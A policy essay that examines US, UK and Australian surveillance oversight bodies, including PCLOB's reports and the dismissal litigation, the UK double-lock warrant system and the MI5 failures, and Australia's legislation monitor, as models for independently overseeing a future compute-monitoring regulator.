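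The board reviews counterterrorism programs and advises on new ones. It must report to Congress and the president at least twice a year, include dissenting members' views, and publish as much as secrecy allows. Agencies must give it the records it needs, including classified ones, although Congress excluded covert action in 2015. The board has no subpoena power, but a majority of its members can ask the Attorney General to subpoena a company's records. An Attorney General who refuses must explain why in writing and notify the judiciary committees of Congress. The board therefore relies on the head of the Justice Department, one of the departments it reviews most often, to compel a private company to hand over records.

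Because its mandate covers only counterterrorism, the board also has no authority over export controls or most other ways of monitoring compute. Congress would have to extend that mandate or create a similar body.

### The phone-records report of 2014

The board's most influential report, published on January 23, 2014, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Since 2006 the surveillance court had let the NSA collect these records, which showed who called whom, when and for how long. The legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the FBI to demand business records relevant to an authorized investigation. More than a dozen judges had renewed the program, but none wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed it until August 2013, after Edward Snowden had made the program public.

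Three of the board's five members concluded that the statute did not allow the NSA's collection of call records. They reasoned that the records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the word "relevant" would set no limit if it covered every call record in the country. The statute also let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records, and it did not provide for orders making phone companies hand over new records every day. The majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation, and recommended ending it. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and would have kept the program with more safeguards.

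Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015. The new law left the records with the phone companies and required the government to get a court order, based on a specific term such as a phone number, before obtaining them. It also let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers, which was similar to another of the board's recommendations.

The board's report was one of several pressures to end the program. A separate panel of presidential advisers had recommended ending it in December 2013. President Obama promised to end it in its existing form six days before the board's report came out, though the board had already briefed him on its conclusions. In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held that the program was unlawful, and Section 215 was about to expire.

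That court agreed with the board's reading of the statute, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted. In a later case about Section 702, the same appeals court took its description of the program largely from the board's public report because many of the procedures were still secret. The board's most distinctive contribution is probably that its members can read the classified files and then describe a program publicly in enough detail for judges and legislators to argue about it.

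### How much of its advice the government took

The board was less critical of Section 702. In a July 2014 report, it found the core of the program lawful and valuable and made ten recommendations. One was that NSA and CIA analysts should write down why a search for an American was likely to return foreign intelligence. In February 2016 the board reviewed all 22 recommendations from its two 2014 reports and found that the government had at least partly carried out each one or taken significant steps toward doing so.

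That is a good record for a body with no power to compel anyone, but the measure is generous. Ending a national program and rewording a procedure each count as one recommendation, and unfinished work counts too. The measure also omits advice the board never agreed to give. In 2014 the members knew that the FBI routinely searched Section 702 data in ordinary criminal cases, but they disagreed about how much to restrict those searches. The FBI's misuse of its searches later became the surveillance court's longest dispute with the Bureau.

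In September 2023, the board voted three to two for its second report on Section 702, which made 19 recommendations. The most important was that the surveillance court should approve each search for information about Americans, with exceptions for emergencies and consent. The following April, an amendment requiring a warrant for such searches failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. Congress instead wrote many of the FBI's own reforms into law, which was closer to what the two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, had favored.

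Congress did adopt some of the majority's smaller ideas. It permanently banned "abouts" collection and gave outside lawyers a larger role in certification cases. Simply counting the adopted recommendations would make the 2023 report look moderately successful, even though Congress rejected its main proposal. That proposal fell one vote short in the House, and if it had passed, the same count would have understated the report's success.

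### Years without a quorum

The board has lacked a quorum for nearly half the time since January 2008, when the terms of its original members ended.

| Period without a quorum | How it began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | The original members' terms ended, and the Senate had confirmed no one under the new law | The Senate confirmed four members |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Members resigned or reached the end of their terms | The Senate confirmed new members |
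| 2021 to February 2022 | Members left | The Senate confirmed new members |
| January 2025 to the present | The president dismissed three members | It has not ended |

The first gap lasted more than four years and covered parts of two presidencies. The Senate did not confirm a chair until May 2013, a month before Snowden's leaks. If the leaks had come a year earlier, no working board would have existed to examine the phone-records program.

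The board has been disabled four times, and only the latest case began with dismissals. In the other three, the president and the Senate left its seats empty, which a law against dismissing members would not have prevented.

Without a quorum, the board can't open new projects or adopt findings. In October 2024, not long before it lost its quorum, it adopted a policy that lets staff finish projects the members have already approved and publish the results as staff reports.

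### The dismissals and the lawsuit

On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats and asked them to resign within two days. The White House then fired them without giving a reason. Trump had nominated two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, in his first term. The third, the chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, had only days left to serve. Beth Williams, the one remaining Republican, kept her seat.

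LeBlanc and Felten sued, and on May 21, 2025, Judge Reggie Walton, a former presiding judge of the surveillance court, ruled in their favor. He concluded that the board's structure and function made clear that Congress meant to protect its members, and he ordered the government to treat both men as if they had never left. Walton accepted that the 2007 law does not say when a president may dismiss a member, and he counted it against the members that Congress had rewritten the law without adding a rule on dismissal. The members' fixed terms don't settle the matter, because courts treat a fixed term only as a limit on how long a member may serve.

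The order lasted less than six weeks before three D.C. Circuit judges suspended it on July 1 in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power to dismiss officials, and that courts have inferred a limit only for officials who decide cases. Because the board only analyzes and advises, its members had no implied protection. Under this reasoning, a board that can only give advice has less protection than a tribunal when the statute doesn't address dismissal.

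On July 18, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In October, the court put the appeal on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

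### What the Supreme Court decided and left open

The FTC regulates competition and protects consumers. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service did not fit the administration's priorities.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The FTC exercises a great deal of this power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the government's name. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it set up dozens of independent agencies.

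The justices did not define the limits of executive power. They noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress legislate, and they did not settle the status of specialized courts such as the Tax Court. They also treated the Federal Reserve separately because of its history.

A board that only investigates and informs could fit within that opening. But *Slaughter* concerned whether Congress may protect officials from dismissal, and the privacy board's members must first show that their statute gives them such protection. They could lose on that point without a court ever deciding whether the protection would be constitutional. Congress could protect future members by adding one sentence to the statute, if a president would sign it.

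The appeal was still undecided in mid-November 2026. In *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, James (2026) argued on November 13 that the outcome could affect how other agencies operate. Four days later, in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, Birle (2026) reported that an appeals panel was considering dismissals from two obscure boards, one of which is probably the privacy board.

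A victory would come too late to restore the board's quorum. Felten's term ended in January 2025, and the extra year the law allows ended in January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he returned and Williams stayed, the board would have two members, too few for a quorum.

### A report from a board with one member

The members had approved a new study of Section 702 in December 2024, a month before the dismissals. LeBlanc and Felten told the court that without them the board was very unlikely to finish the study before Congress had to vote on renewal. The government called this speculation. Staff published a report on April 2, 2026, ten weeks before Congress let the section lapse, but the board never voted on the report.

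Staff concluded that Section 702 remained one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working. According to PCLOB, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained NSA information from the program. Staff worried that the FBI might now be searching the data for information about Americans too rarely and could miss threats. They also suggested that agencies might not be using the data enough to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States.

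The 2024 law widened the definition of a provider, and the government told the board that it had kept its promise to Congress to apply that definition narrowly. Companies that rent out compute can take some comfort from this, although the assurance came from the agencies using the power.

Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* quotes several critics. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called the report the product of one member who was hostile to civil liberties concerns. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called it "a BethCLOB report". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, objected that the only member left was a former Trump appointee; Williams had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term. A board spokesperson replied that the board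 continued to produce professional staff reports under rules the full board had adopted in October 2024.

The reply answers the legal objection but not the one about independence. Williams had dissented from the board's 2023 call for court approval of searches, and in 2026 she published an op-ed urging Congress to renew Section 702. This doesn't mean the staff got their facts wrong. Like the staff, the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the FBI's compliance had improved. Staff have also criticized the FBI in another report, which, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, found that the Bureau's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and had little effect on where it put its resources.

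The clearest loss is disagreement among members who have seen the same secret files. In 2014 and 2023, such members published opposing conclusions, which Congress could weigh against each other. With no Democrats on the board, nobody with that access could write a dissent arguing that the 2024 reforms had not gone far enough.

The board may soon have no members. Williams's term ended on January 29, 2026, and her extra year runs out on January 29, 2027 unless the Senate confirms her again. Staff could try to continue under the 2024 policy, but no Senate-confirmed official would be responsible for their work. An empty board could also cause trouble for companies that send personal data from the European Union to the United States. When the EU agreed to allow these transfers in 2023, it relied partly on the board to review American safeguards. Williams met the responsible European commissioner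 in July 2026 to discuss that role. The commissioner would find the arrangement harder to defend if the board had no members.

### How a new overseer could still be independent

*Slaughter* probably rules out making the compute regulator itself an independent commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) advises that Congress likely can no longer protect the heads of commissions that wield executive power from removal without cause. Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter* reports that the Supreme Court has since declined to hear an appeal by a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board. A president will therefore control whoever collects the compute reports, but Congress has more freedom in designing the body that checks the collector.

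Federal judges are the safest choice legally, since the Constitution gives them life tenure and *Slaughter* doesn't affect them. They are also the only overseers who could clearly be independent and have the power to refuse. But the Constitution limits them to deciding cases and closely related tasks, such as approving warrants. A judge could approve or reject the regulator's rules each year but could not look through its files for problems or advise Congress on whether a reporting threshold is sensible.

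An office inside Congress could do that work. The GAO, Congress's audit office, can already see export licensing records, and Congress could require it to review compute monitoring regularly. Such an office could investigate and publish its findings, but it could not approve or block the regulator's decisions. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), a case about the head of the GAO, that Congress may not give executive power to an official it can remove.

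Attaching an oversight body to Congress does not guarantee protection from the president either. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, but Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration is asking the appeals court in Washington to let it remove the office's head, Shira Perlmutter. An office that only read files and wrote reports for Congress would have a stronger defense against removal, because the Copyright Office registers works and issues regulations, which look more like executive tasks than auditing does.

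Congress could also create a board like PCLOB and state plainly that the president may dismiss its members only for cause. That protection against dismissal would be weaker the more power the board had. In the Congressional Research Service's account of *Slaughter*, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A board would not be using executive power if it only examined the regulator's logs and published its findings, but it would come closer if it could subpoena cloud companies or cancel orders against them. No court has said exactly where the line is, so a cautious Congress would leave those powers to judges.

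Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, offers a more promising precedent. In 2020 the head of its parent agency fired the directors of several networks, and Congress responded with a law requiring a majority vote of a separate board to appoint or remove a network director. In January 2025 Trump dismissed six of that board's seven members. Officials then tried to remove Michael Abramowitz, the director of Voice of America, although the board no longer had enough members to vote.

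On November 10, 2026, the appeals court in Washington ruled for Abramowitz. Pillard (2026), in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the rule was consistent with the president's constitutional powers. The wording of the law mattered greatly, because Congress had stated who had to approve a dismissal at Voice of America. It did not do this for the privacy board when it made the board more independent in 2007, but removed the phrase saying that members served at the president's pleasure without replacing it.

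Congress could give a compute inspector the same protection, but it might not last. Abramowitz is an inferior officer, meaning an official who works under another official rather than directly under the president. *Slaughter* did not settle whether presidents can dismiss such officers themselves. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reports that another appeals court will review the firing of two immigration judges, after an administrative board treated them as inferior officers whom the president could dismiss freely. The Supreme Court could also take up Abramowitz's case. Democratic presidents appointed all three judges who ruled for Abramowitz, and Trump appointed all three who suspended the ruling for the privacy board members, so predicting the next panel's decision is risky.

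An inspector with this protection would also need a superior. If that superior were the Commerce Secretary, the inspector would work for the department under inspection. Congress could put the inspector in another department and require a party-balanced board to approve both the inspector's appointment and dismissal. A president could still dismiss the board's members and nominate more cooperative ones, but the Senate would have to confirm them.

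Abramowitz's case also shows a way to deal with empty seats. The president lost little by dismissing the privacy board's members, since this left the intelligence agencies with less oversight, whereas dismissing the broadcasting board's members left officials unable to remove Abramowitz. A compute law could create a similar incentive by making the regulator's power to demand each type of report lapse unless an outside overseer has published a review of it in the past year. A president who wanted the reports would then have a reason to keep the overseer's seats filled.

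A Senate opposed to compute monitoring could end it by refusing to confirm board members. To prevent this, Congress could let the GAO write the yearly review whenever the board lacks a quorum. The law should require the GAO only to publish a review, not to approve the program, because an office of Congress can't hold a veto over the executive branch.

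## The UK double lock: a minister decides and a judge approves

In Britain, one office both approves surveillance and inspects it afterwards, while neither of the two American bodies can do both. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner (IPC), currently Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, heads the office. The IPC and about a dozen other Judicial Commissioners decide whether to approve warrants, and the office's inspectors later visit the agencies to see how they used the warrants.

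### How a warrant gets approved

Suppose MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wants to listen to a suspect's calls. Its officers write an application explaining who the suspect is, what they hope to learn, and whose privacy they might invade. Officials at the Home Office check it and pass it to the Home Secretary, who must decide whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A warrant is necessary if it serves national security, the fight against serious crime, or economic interests that bear on national security, and proportionate if the likely benefit justifies the intrusion and officers couldn't reasonably get the information less intrusively.

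If the minister agrees, a Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on both points, as the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires. Except in urgent cases, MI5 can't start until the commissioner approves. The warrant lasts six months, and both the minister and a commissioner must approve any renewal.

A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The agency can then improve its application, or the minister can ask the IPC to decide. The Act provides no further appeal. Since October 2024, a deputy has been able to make that final decision if the IPC is unavailable. Nobody asks the IPC to reconsider an approval, because only the warrant's target would have a reason to ask, and the target doesn't know about the warrant.

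Some intrusive powers fall outside this procedure. When the police want to hack a phone, a chief constable usually makes the first decision instead of a minister. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), ministers signed 528 warrants in 2024 that did not need a judge's approval. Of these, 436 were for intelligence agencies to interfere with property, for instance by planting a bug, and 92 were for acts abroad.

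### Whether the judge decides or only checks the minister

Under the Act, a commissioner must apply "the same principles as would be applied by a court" in judicial review, the procedure for challenging government decisions. Traditionally, the judge asks whether the minister followed the law and reached a conclusion that a reasonable minister could reach. If so, the judge must let the decision stand, even if they would have decided differently.

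Critics argued during the debates of 2015 and 2016 that this would make the judge's approval close to a formality. David Anderson, the lawyer who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws at the time, had recommended that judges issue the warrants themselves. Theresa May, then Home Secretary, wanted ministers to keep the decision because they answer to Parliament for it.

Defenders of the wording replied that judicial review had become stricter. When a decision interferes with a human right, a British court decides for itself whether the interference is proportionate, although it gives weight to the minister's view of a threat. Parliament also required commissioners to consider each warrant with "a sufficient degree of care" to meet the Act's privacy duties. In a later notice on their approach (IPCO, 2018), the commissioners refused to limit themselves to asking whether a minister had been irrational,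 because that test would not provide an independent safeguard. But the notice isn't a statute, so a later commissioner could read the Act's wording more narrowly.

The figures for 2024 offer some evidence about how the commissioners behave:

| Type of decision | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking a target's devices | 3,036 | 8 |
| Examining a target's messages in bulk data | 209 | 0 |
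| Bulk collection or hacking | 80 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping confidential lawyer-client material | 144 | 3 |

Commissioners refused 10 of the 6,543 warrants, or about 0.15 percent. They refused three requests to keep lawyer-client material, or about 2 percent. For those requests, the law has the commissioner weigh the public interest directly instead of reviewing someone else's decision. The critics would expect the higher rate, but three refusals are too few to settle the argument.

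The number of refusals also understates the judges' influence. In 93 cases, they asked the applicant for clarification, and most of those applications then succeeded, sometimes after the applicant revised them.

Under either standard, a commissioner works mainly from the agency's papers and hears no opposing lawyer. Even a commissioner who weighs proportionality very strictly can therefore approve a bad warrant if the facts in the application are wrong, so the dispute over the standard matters less than it might seem.

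### When one approval covers many people

A bulk warrant lets an intelligence agency collect data about large numbers of people and search it later. It may cover messages to and from people abroad, records of who contacted whom, or datasets such as a telephone directory. As usual, the minister and the commissioner consider whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. They also approve a list of "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the data. Analysts then choose their own searches, much as they do under Section 702, but they need further approval to read the messages of someone in Britain or to look for a journalist's source.

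The list of purposes is supposed to limit those searches, but the agencies include the full range in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. Nobody has ever applied to modify one. IPCO suspects that some of the descriptions are too general, although it accepts that agencies may need room to respond to a sudden crisis. A compute regulator could just as easily attach every permitted purpose to every request for data, and a judge's approval of the list would then limit very little.

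The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 loosened the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. A commissioner can now approve a whole category of such datasets, and the agency can add to it without returning to the commissioner each time. When the agencies showed IPCO some draft categories, IPCO objected to the definitions.

The 2024 law also requires a minister and a commissioner to approve an agency's searches of datasets that someone else holds. IPCO warned that auditing these searches might be impossible, because an agency doesn't want to leave a record of names in another organization's system. A compute regulator that searched a cloud company's customer database would face the same difficulty unless it kept its own log.

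Ordinary warrants can also cover a group, and this led to a dispute over data held by American companies. A UK-US agreement lets British agencies demand data directly from US providers. One provider may hold only a contact list for an account, while another holds years of messages. IPCO said MI5 wasn't giving this difference enough thought. MI5 replied that the commissioner's job was to consider the choice of target, not each email address. Leveson ended the dispute by using a statutory power to make every agency state the period of stored data it wanted. MI5 began doing so in late 2024. Commissioners reviewed 3,265 targeting decisions under the agreement in 2024, mostly when an agency first targeted someone under a group warrant.

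The Home Secretary can also issue notices to companies. A notice may require a company to keep records of its customers' communications, to maintain the technical means of handing over data (the kind Apple has fought), or to take other steps for national security. A commissioner must approve each notice. A company that objects can ask for a review, in which a technical board and a commissioner take evidence from both the company and the government. The Home Secretary then decides whether to keep the notice in force, which requires the IPC's approval. Commissioners almost never hear from the other side when they review a warrant.

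Until 2024 these notices had no expiration date. Notices for technical means or national security now lapse after two years unless the Home Secretary and a commissioner renew them. IPCO welcomed the change because, under the old rules, it might never have seen a notice again unless the notice's details changed.

### The office that checks requests for records

British law distinguishes the content of a communication from communications data, which is the who, where, when and how, including an account holder's identity and the times someone connected to a service. Of all British records, these are the most like the customer records that a cloud company would keep under a compute law. The Act's definition of a telecommunications operator is already broad enough to include many cloud companies.

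For years, police and intelligence agencies largely approved their own requests for such data. One result was the case of Vincent Kearney, a former BBC journalist. RPC's *Take 10* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 and two police forces had unlawfully obtained data about him between 2006 and 2018. They had not adequately considered alternatives or shown a compelling public interest. MI5 and the Northern Ireland police had to pay Kearney £10,000 each.

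The Office for Communications Data Authorisations began taking over most approvals in 2019, after the European Union's highest court ruled that an independent body should make these decisions. It became part of IPCO in March 2024. Trained officials make most decisions, but a Judicial Commissioner must approve any request meant to identify a journalist's source.

A police officer first writes down which records the investigation needs and why. A specialist in the force checks the request and sends it to the office. An official there can approve it, return it for more work, or reject it. The office aims to answer the most pressing requests it handles within six working hours, others by the end of the next working day, and the rest within six working days.

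The office received 329,098 applications in 2024, up 45 percent from 2020. It approved 291,345 and rejected only 65, but it returned 29,129, about 9 percent of those it decided, most often because the applicant had not shown that the data was necessary. Police withdrew most of the others. Even if IPCO's whole budget had gone to this work, each application would have cost less than £50. Checking requests one by one is therefore affordable, and a compute regulator would probably make far fewer requests.

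Speed is a weakness. By April 2024, police were marking a quarter of their requests as needing an answer within six hours, more than double the share in 2019. Inspectors found that some forces were misusing this category. Routine requests waited longer as a result. After IPCO complained, the share fell to 18 percent by November.

Agencies can also obtain data without going through the office. Intelligence agencies approve their own requests for communications data when the grounds are national security. MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had also arranged for companies to hand over data voluntarily. Under an official code, they were not to invite companies to do this by relying on exemptions in data protection law. The agencies argued that no exemption was needed, because customers could learn from published statutes that a company might share their data. Leveson called this "wholly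 unrealistic" and concluded that both agencies had made an error.

But Leveson accepted that following the code strictly would be unworkable, because an agency often can't know in advance whether a company holds the information as communications data. The government removed the rule from the new code in June 2025. A law that requires approval only for compulsory demands would likewise let a cloud company that wanted to please its regulator hand over information voluntarily without approval.

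### Who appoints the commissioner, and who pays

The Prime Minister appoints the IPC, but the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* limits the choice to someone jointly recommended by the Lord Chancellor (a government minister) and the heads of the judiciary in England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The candidate must hold, or have held, high judicial office. The other commissioners need the IPC's recommendation as well. Each commissioner serves for three years and can be reappointed. Dismissing one early requires a vote of both houses of Parliament, unless the commissioner goes bankrupt, is disqualified as a company director, or is sentenced to prison.

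These rules give a commissioner much stronger protection than the American privacy board's members turned out to have. The three-year term is less reassuring, because a commissioner who wants another needs the Prime Minister's agreement. Many commissioners are near the end of long careers, which probably makes them less anxious to please.

The 2024 law lets the IPC appoint up to two deputies. The IPC can also appoint temporary commissioners if the IPC and the Home Secretary agree that exceptional circumstances have caused a shortage. Sir John Goldring, the long-serving deputy, retired in July 2026, and Leveson chose Lord Hughes and Sir Peter Gross to replace him (IPCO's *Sir John Goldring Retires as Deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner* (2026)).

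IPCO is least independent in its funding. The Home Office sets its budget, even though IPCO reviews the Home Secretary's decisions and inspects the department. For 2025/26 it received £15.31 million, about 4 percent less than the year before. In October 2024 IPCO cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and each commissioner's working time from 90 days a year to 80, reducing the total days available by nearly a quarter. IPCO said this would not harm its work on approvals, but warned that further cuts would probably mean slower decisions on records or fewer and shallower inspections.

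### What inspectors can see

The office oversees about 600 public bodies and carried out 393 inspections in 2024, including 36 of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. Inspectors can interview staff and examine records, and the IPC can compel an agency to produce documents. When inspecting, commissioners must avoid harming national security or disrupting operations. Parliament exempted warrant decisions from that duty, so a judge can refuse a warrant even if the agency says it will lose an operation.

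The IPC's access to documents was first seriously tested in 2023, when inspectors at the Foreign Office noticed that some applications for action abroad mentioned documents the inspectors hadn't seen, and asked for them. On July 3, 2024, the day before a general election, the Foreign Secretary refused, arguing that the documents were outside the IPC's remit. No public body had refused the IPC a document before. After the government changed, Leveson sent the new Foreign Secretary a legal analysis and a formal demand. He received the documents in September, about ten months after the inspectors had asked for them.

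Inspectors can also find problems that would not appear in a warrant application. In 2023 they asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their USB sticks, tablets and laptops. Both agencies could not find a considerable number of devices that might have held secret material, although most of the missing devices were encrypted or needed a PIN. The agencies now track each device from issue to return.

### How British agencies report errors

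The agencies themselves report most of the errors IPCO investigates. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222 the year before. MI5 accounted for 203, and more than half of those concerned bulk personal datasets. MI5 had begun checking more carefully the reasons its staff gave for looking at these datasets, and most of the errors it found were typing mistakes, so the increase is less worrying than it looks. IPCO was more worried about the National Crime Agency, which reported 47 errors in handling intercepted material, up from 18. Some of those came from a search for old mistakes, but the rate had not begun to fall by the end of the year.

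Police, other public bodies and companies made 1,730 errors with communications data that led to a disclosure, equal to 0.5 percent of authorizations. The most dangerous kind is matching an internet address to the wrong customer. IPCO carried out 29 investigations into serious errors in 2020 (Jacques, 2022, *Report published on use of covert powers*). Four involved significant harm, and three of those concerned uploads of indecent images. A compute regulator could make a similar mistake by linking an illegal training run to the wrong cloud account.

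The IPC must tell a person about an error if it caused them significant harm and telling them is in the public interest. In 2024 no error met this standard. IPCO investigated nine possible cases in which police, trying to save someone in danger, went to the wrong address. It decided that the residents had not suffered enough harm to require telling them about the error.

The duty also covers only errors by public bodies. Companies made 360 of the year's errors with communications data, and in 2024 a fault in one operator's systems affected the records it gave to every police force. The 2024 amendments require operators to report personal data breaches involving these powers to IPCO, and allow the people affected to be told in serious cases. A compute law would need a similar rule from the start, because much of the information would come from cloud companies' systems.

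In one of the oddest cases, housing ministry officials investigating unsafe cladding on apartment buildings hired contractors, who used intermediaries with a false cover story to question 17 people in the property business. This counted as using covert human sources, but the ministry had no policies for it and no official with the power to authorize it. The ministry reported itself in October 2023, about a year after the first operation began. Like the housing ministry, a compute regulator with no tradition of spying might well slip into it through its contractors while investigating smuggled chips.

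### The data systems MI5 did not explain

The most serious known failure of the double lock concerned how MI5 stored data, a problem that began before the double lock existed. British law requires an agency to control who copies the material it collects under warrants, and to delete it when it is no longer needed. For years MI5 kept some of this data in computer systems where it couldn't be sure it was meeting either requirement. MI5 had serious warnings about the problem but did not properly tell the Home Office or, later, the commissioners. Ministers and judges kept approving warrants on the assurance that the safeguards worked.

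MI5 told the IPC, then Sir Adrian Fulford, in early 2019, and the Home Secretary informed Parliament that May. Documents released in a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty showed that Fulford considered MI5's handling of the data "undoubtedly unlawful". In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5 had broken the law from late 2014 until April 2019. It also criticized the Home Office for failing to make adequate inquiries from December 2016 despite signs of trouble. But the tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

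The judge's approval had added little protection, because the judge relied on the same assurance as the minister. The combined office was more useful once that assurance proved false. Fulford sent inspectors to MI5 within weeks, and the commissioners then demanded more proof before approving its warrants. An American judge who suspected a similar problem would have had to ask the Justice Department to investigate.

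### The agent and the false evidence

The second MI5 case concerned an informant called Agent X in court. Agencies authorize their own informants, so the case tested the IPC's inspections rather than the double lock. A BBC investigation found that X, a right-wing extremist, had abused two former partners and used the connection with MI5 to terrorize one of them, known as Beth. In 2022 the government went to court to stop the BBC from naming X. An MI5 witness testified that the agency had followed its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants were, but an MI5 officer had told a BBC journalist that X was an informant (The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026)).

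IPCO inspected MI5's handling of X that same year, found significant failings and demanded immediate changes. According to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, an early draft of the inspection report contradicted MI5's false testimony to the court, but IPCO rewrote it after MI5 gave it false information. The inspectors had enough access to cast doubt on MI5's account, but their office then accepted MI5's word.

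In July 2025 the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled two courts and the IPC. Two official inquiries had already cleared MI5 of deliberate wrongdoing, but the judges said they "cannot rely on their conclusions", according to the BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*. They recommended a new investigation under the IPC, and the Prime Minister ordered one that September, led by Goldring, then Leveson's deputy. The choice was slightly awkward because IPCO had itself accepted the false account. Despite the Prime Minister's order, MI5 was slow to produce everything. In a December letter, IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC*, Leveson found it "surprising" that relevant material was still emerging more than three years after inspectors first looked at the case.

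Goldring found, in a report published in July 2026, that the officer who told the journalist about X knew throughout what he had done but didn't report it. Others at MI5 also knew that someone had broken the policy. X's file contained evidence that should have led someone to check. MI5 gave IPCO the false assurance twice. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), MI5's lawyers had not explained the duty of candor to the people whose information went into witness statements, assuming that everyone already understood it. MI5 has since begun a program of changes, which IPCO is monitoring.

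On November 3, 2026, the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5 or its officers would not be in the public interest, but left open the possibility of a police case. According to Green's *Spies and judges*, the court's reasons included that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism, that a court was poorly placed to test the evidence, and that it was unclear whom to hold responsible, because MI5 appears to have no legal identity. Green finds the argument about money weak, since water companies and charities pay fines too, but accepts that a court can't simply adopt another investigator's disputed findings.

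A compute law could remove doubt about who is responsible by naming a senior official who must personally sign for the accuracy of what the regulator tells its overseer. It could also require inspectors to keep in their report any evidence that contradicts the regulator's account, even if the regulator says they are mistaken.

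## Australia's security law monitor: reviewing the law and not the operation

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM) reviews security laws themselves, while Britain's commissioners check that agencies follow surveillance laws as written. The monitor is one person, usually a senior lawyer, who examines whether counterterrorism and national security laws work, protect people's rights, are proportionate to the threat and remain necessary. The monitor doesn't approve warrants or inspect agencies. According to INSLM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a separate official, the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, inspects the intelligence agencies and investigates complaints about them.

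An agency can comply fully with a bad law. If a reporting threshold made hundreds of small companies file reports that nobody needed, an inspector would find no compliance incident, because the regulator would be following the law.

### What the 2010 Act lets the monitor do

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (2020), which Parliament has since amended, lets the monitor start a review without anyone's permission. The Prime Minister, the Attorney-General and the parliamentary committee on intelligence can also refer questions. The Prime Minister may decide the order in which the monitor takes up ministers' questions, but nobody can tell the monitor what to conclude. Parliament orders some reviews in advance. When a bill gives agencies new powers, the intelligence committee often recommends that the bill also require the monitor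 to review them, usually three years after it becomes law.

The monitor must also assess whether agencies are using security laws for matters unrelated to security. Compute monitoring would need the same check, because a list of every company's training runs might also help officials negotiate a trade deal. But the monitor's functions under the Act do not include considering individual complaints or reviewing how agencies set priorities and spend money.

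For 15 years the monitor's own-initiative reviews centered on a list of named laws, which Parliament had to keep up to date. A 2025 Act extends those reviews to all federal national security and counterterrorism laws, according to the PJCIS, the parliamentary committee on intelligence.

The monitor can summon anyone to a hearing, put them under oath, and demand documents with at least 14 days' notice. Refusing without a reasonable excuse can bring six months in prison. Handing over secret material in response to such a demand doesn't break any secrecy law, so an agency can't cite those laws to refuse. The office can demand material "regardless of national security classification", according to the Attorney-General's Department's 2026 recruitment notice, *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM)*, so the next monitor will need one of the government's highest security clearances.

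Hearings are public unless the monitor closes them or a witness is disclosing sensitive operations. If a report contains secrets, the monitor also writes a version without them. The monitor may consult ministers about what to leave out but doesn't need their agreement. The Australian Act gives ministers no right to edit the monitor's reports, whereas the White House once edited the annual report of the American privacy board.

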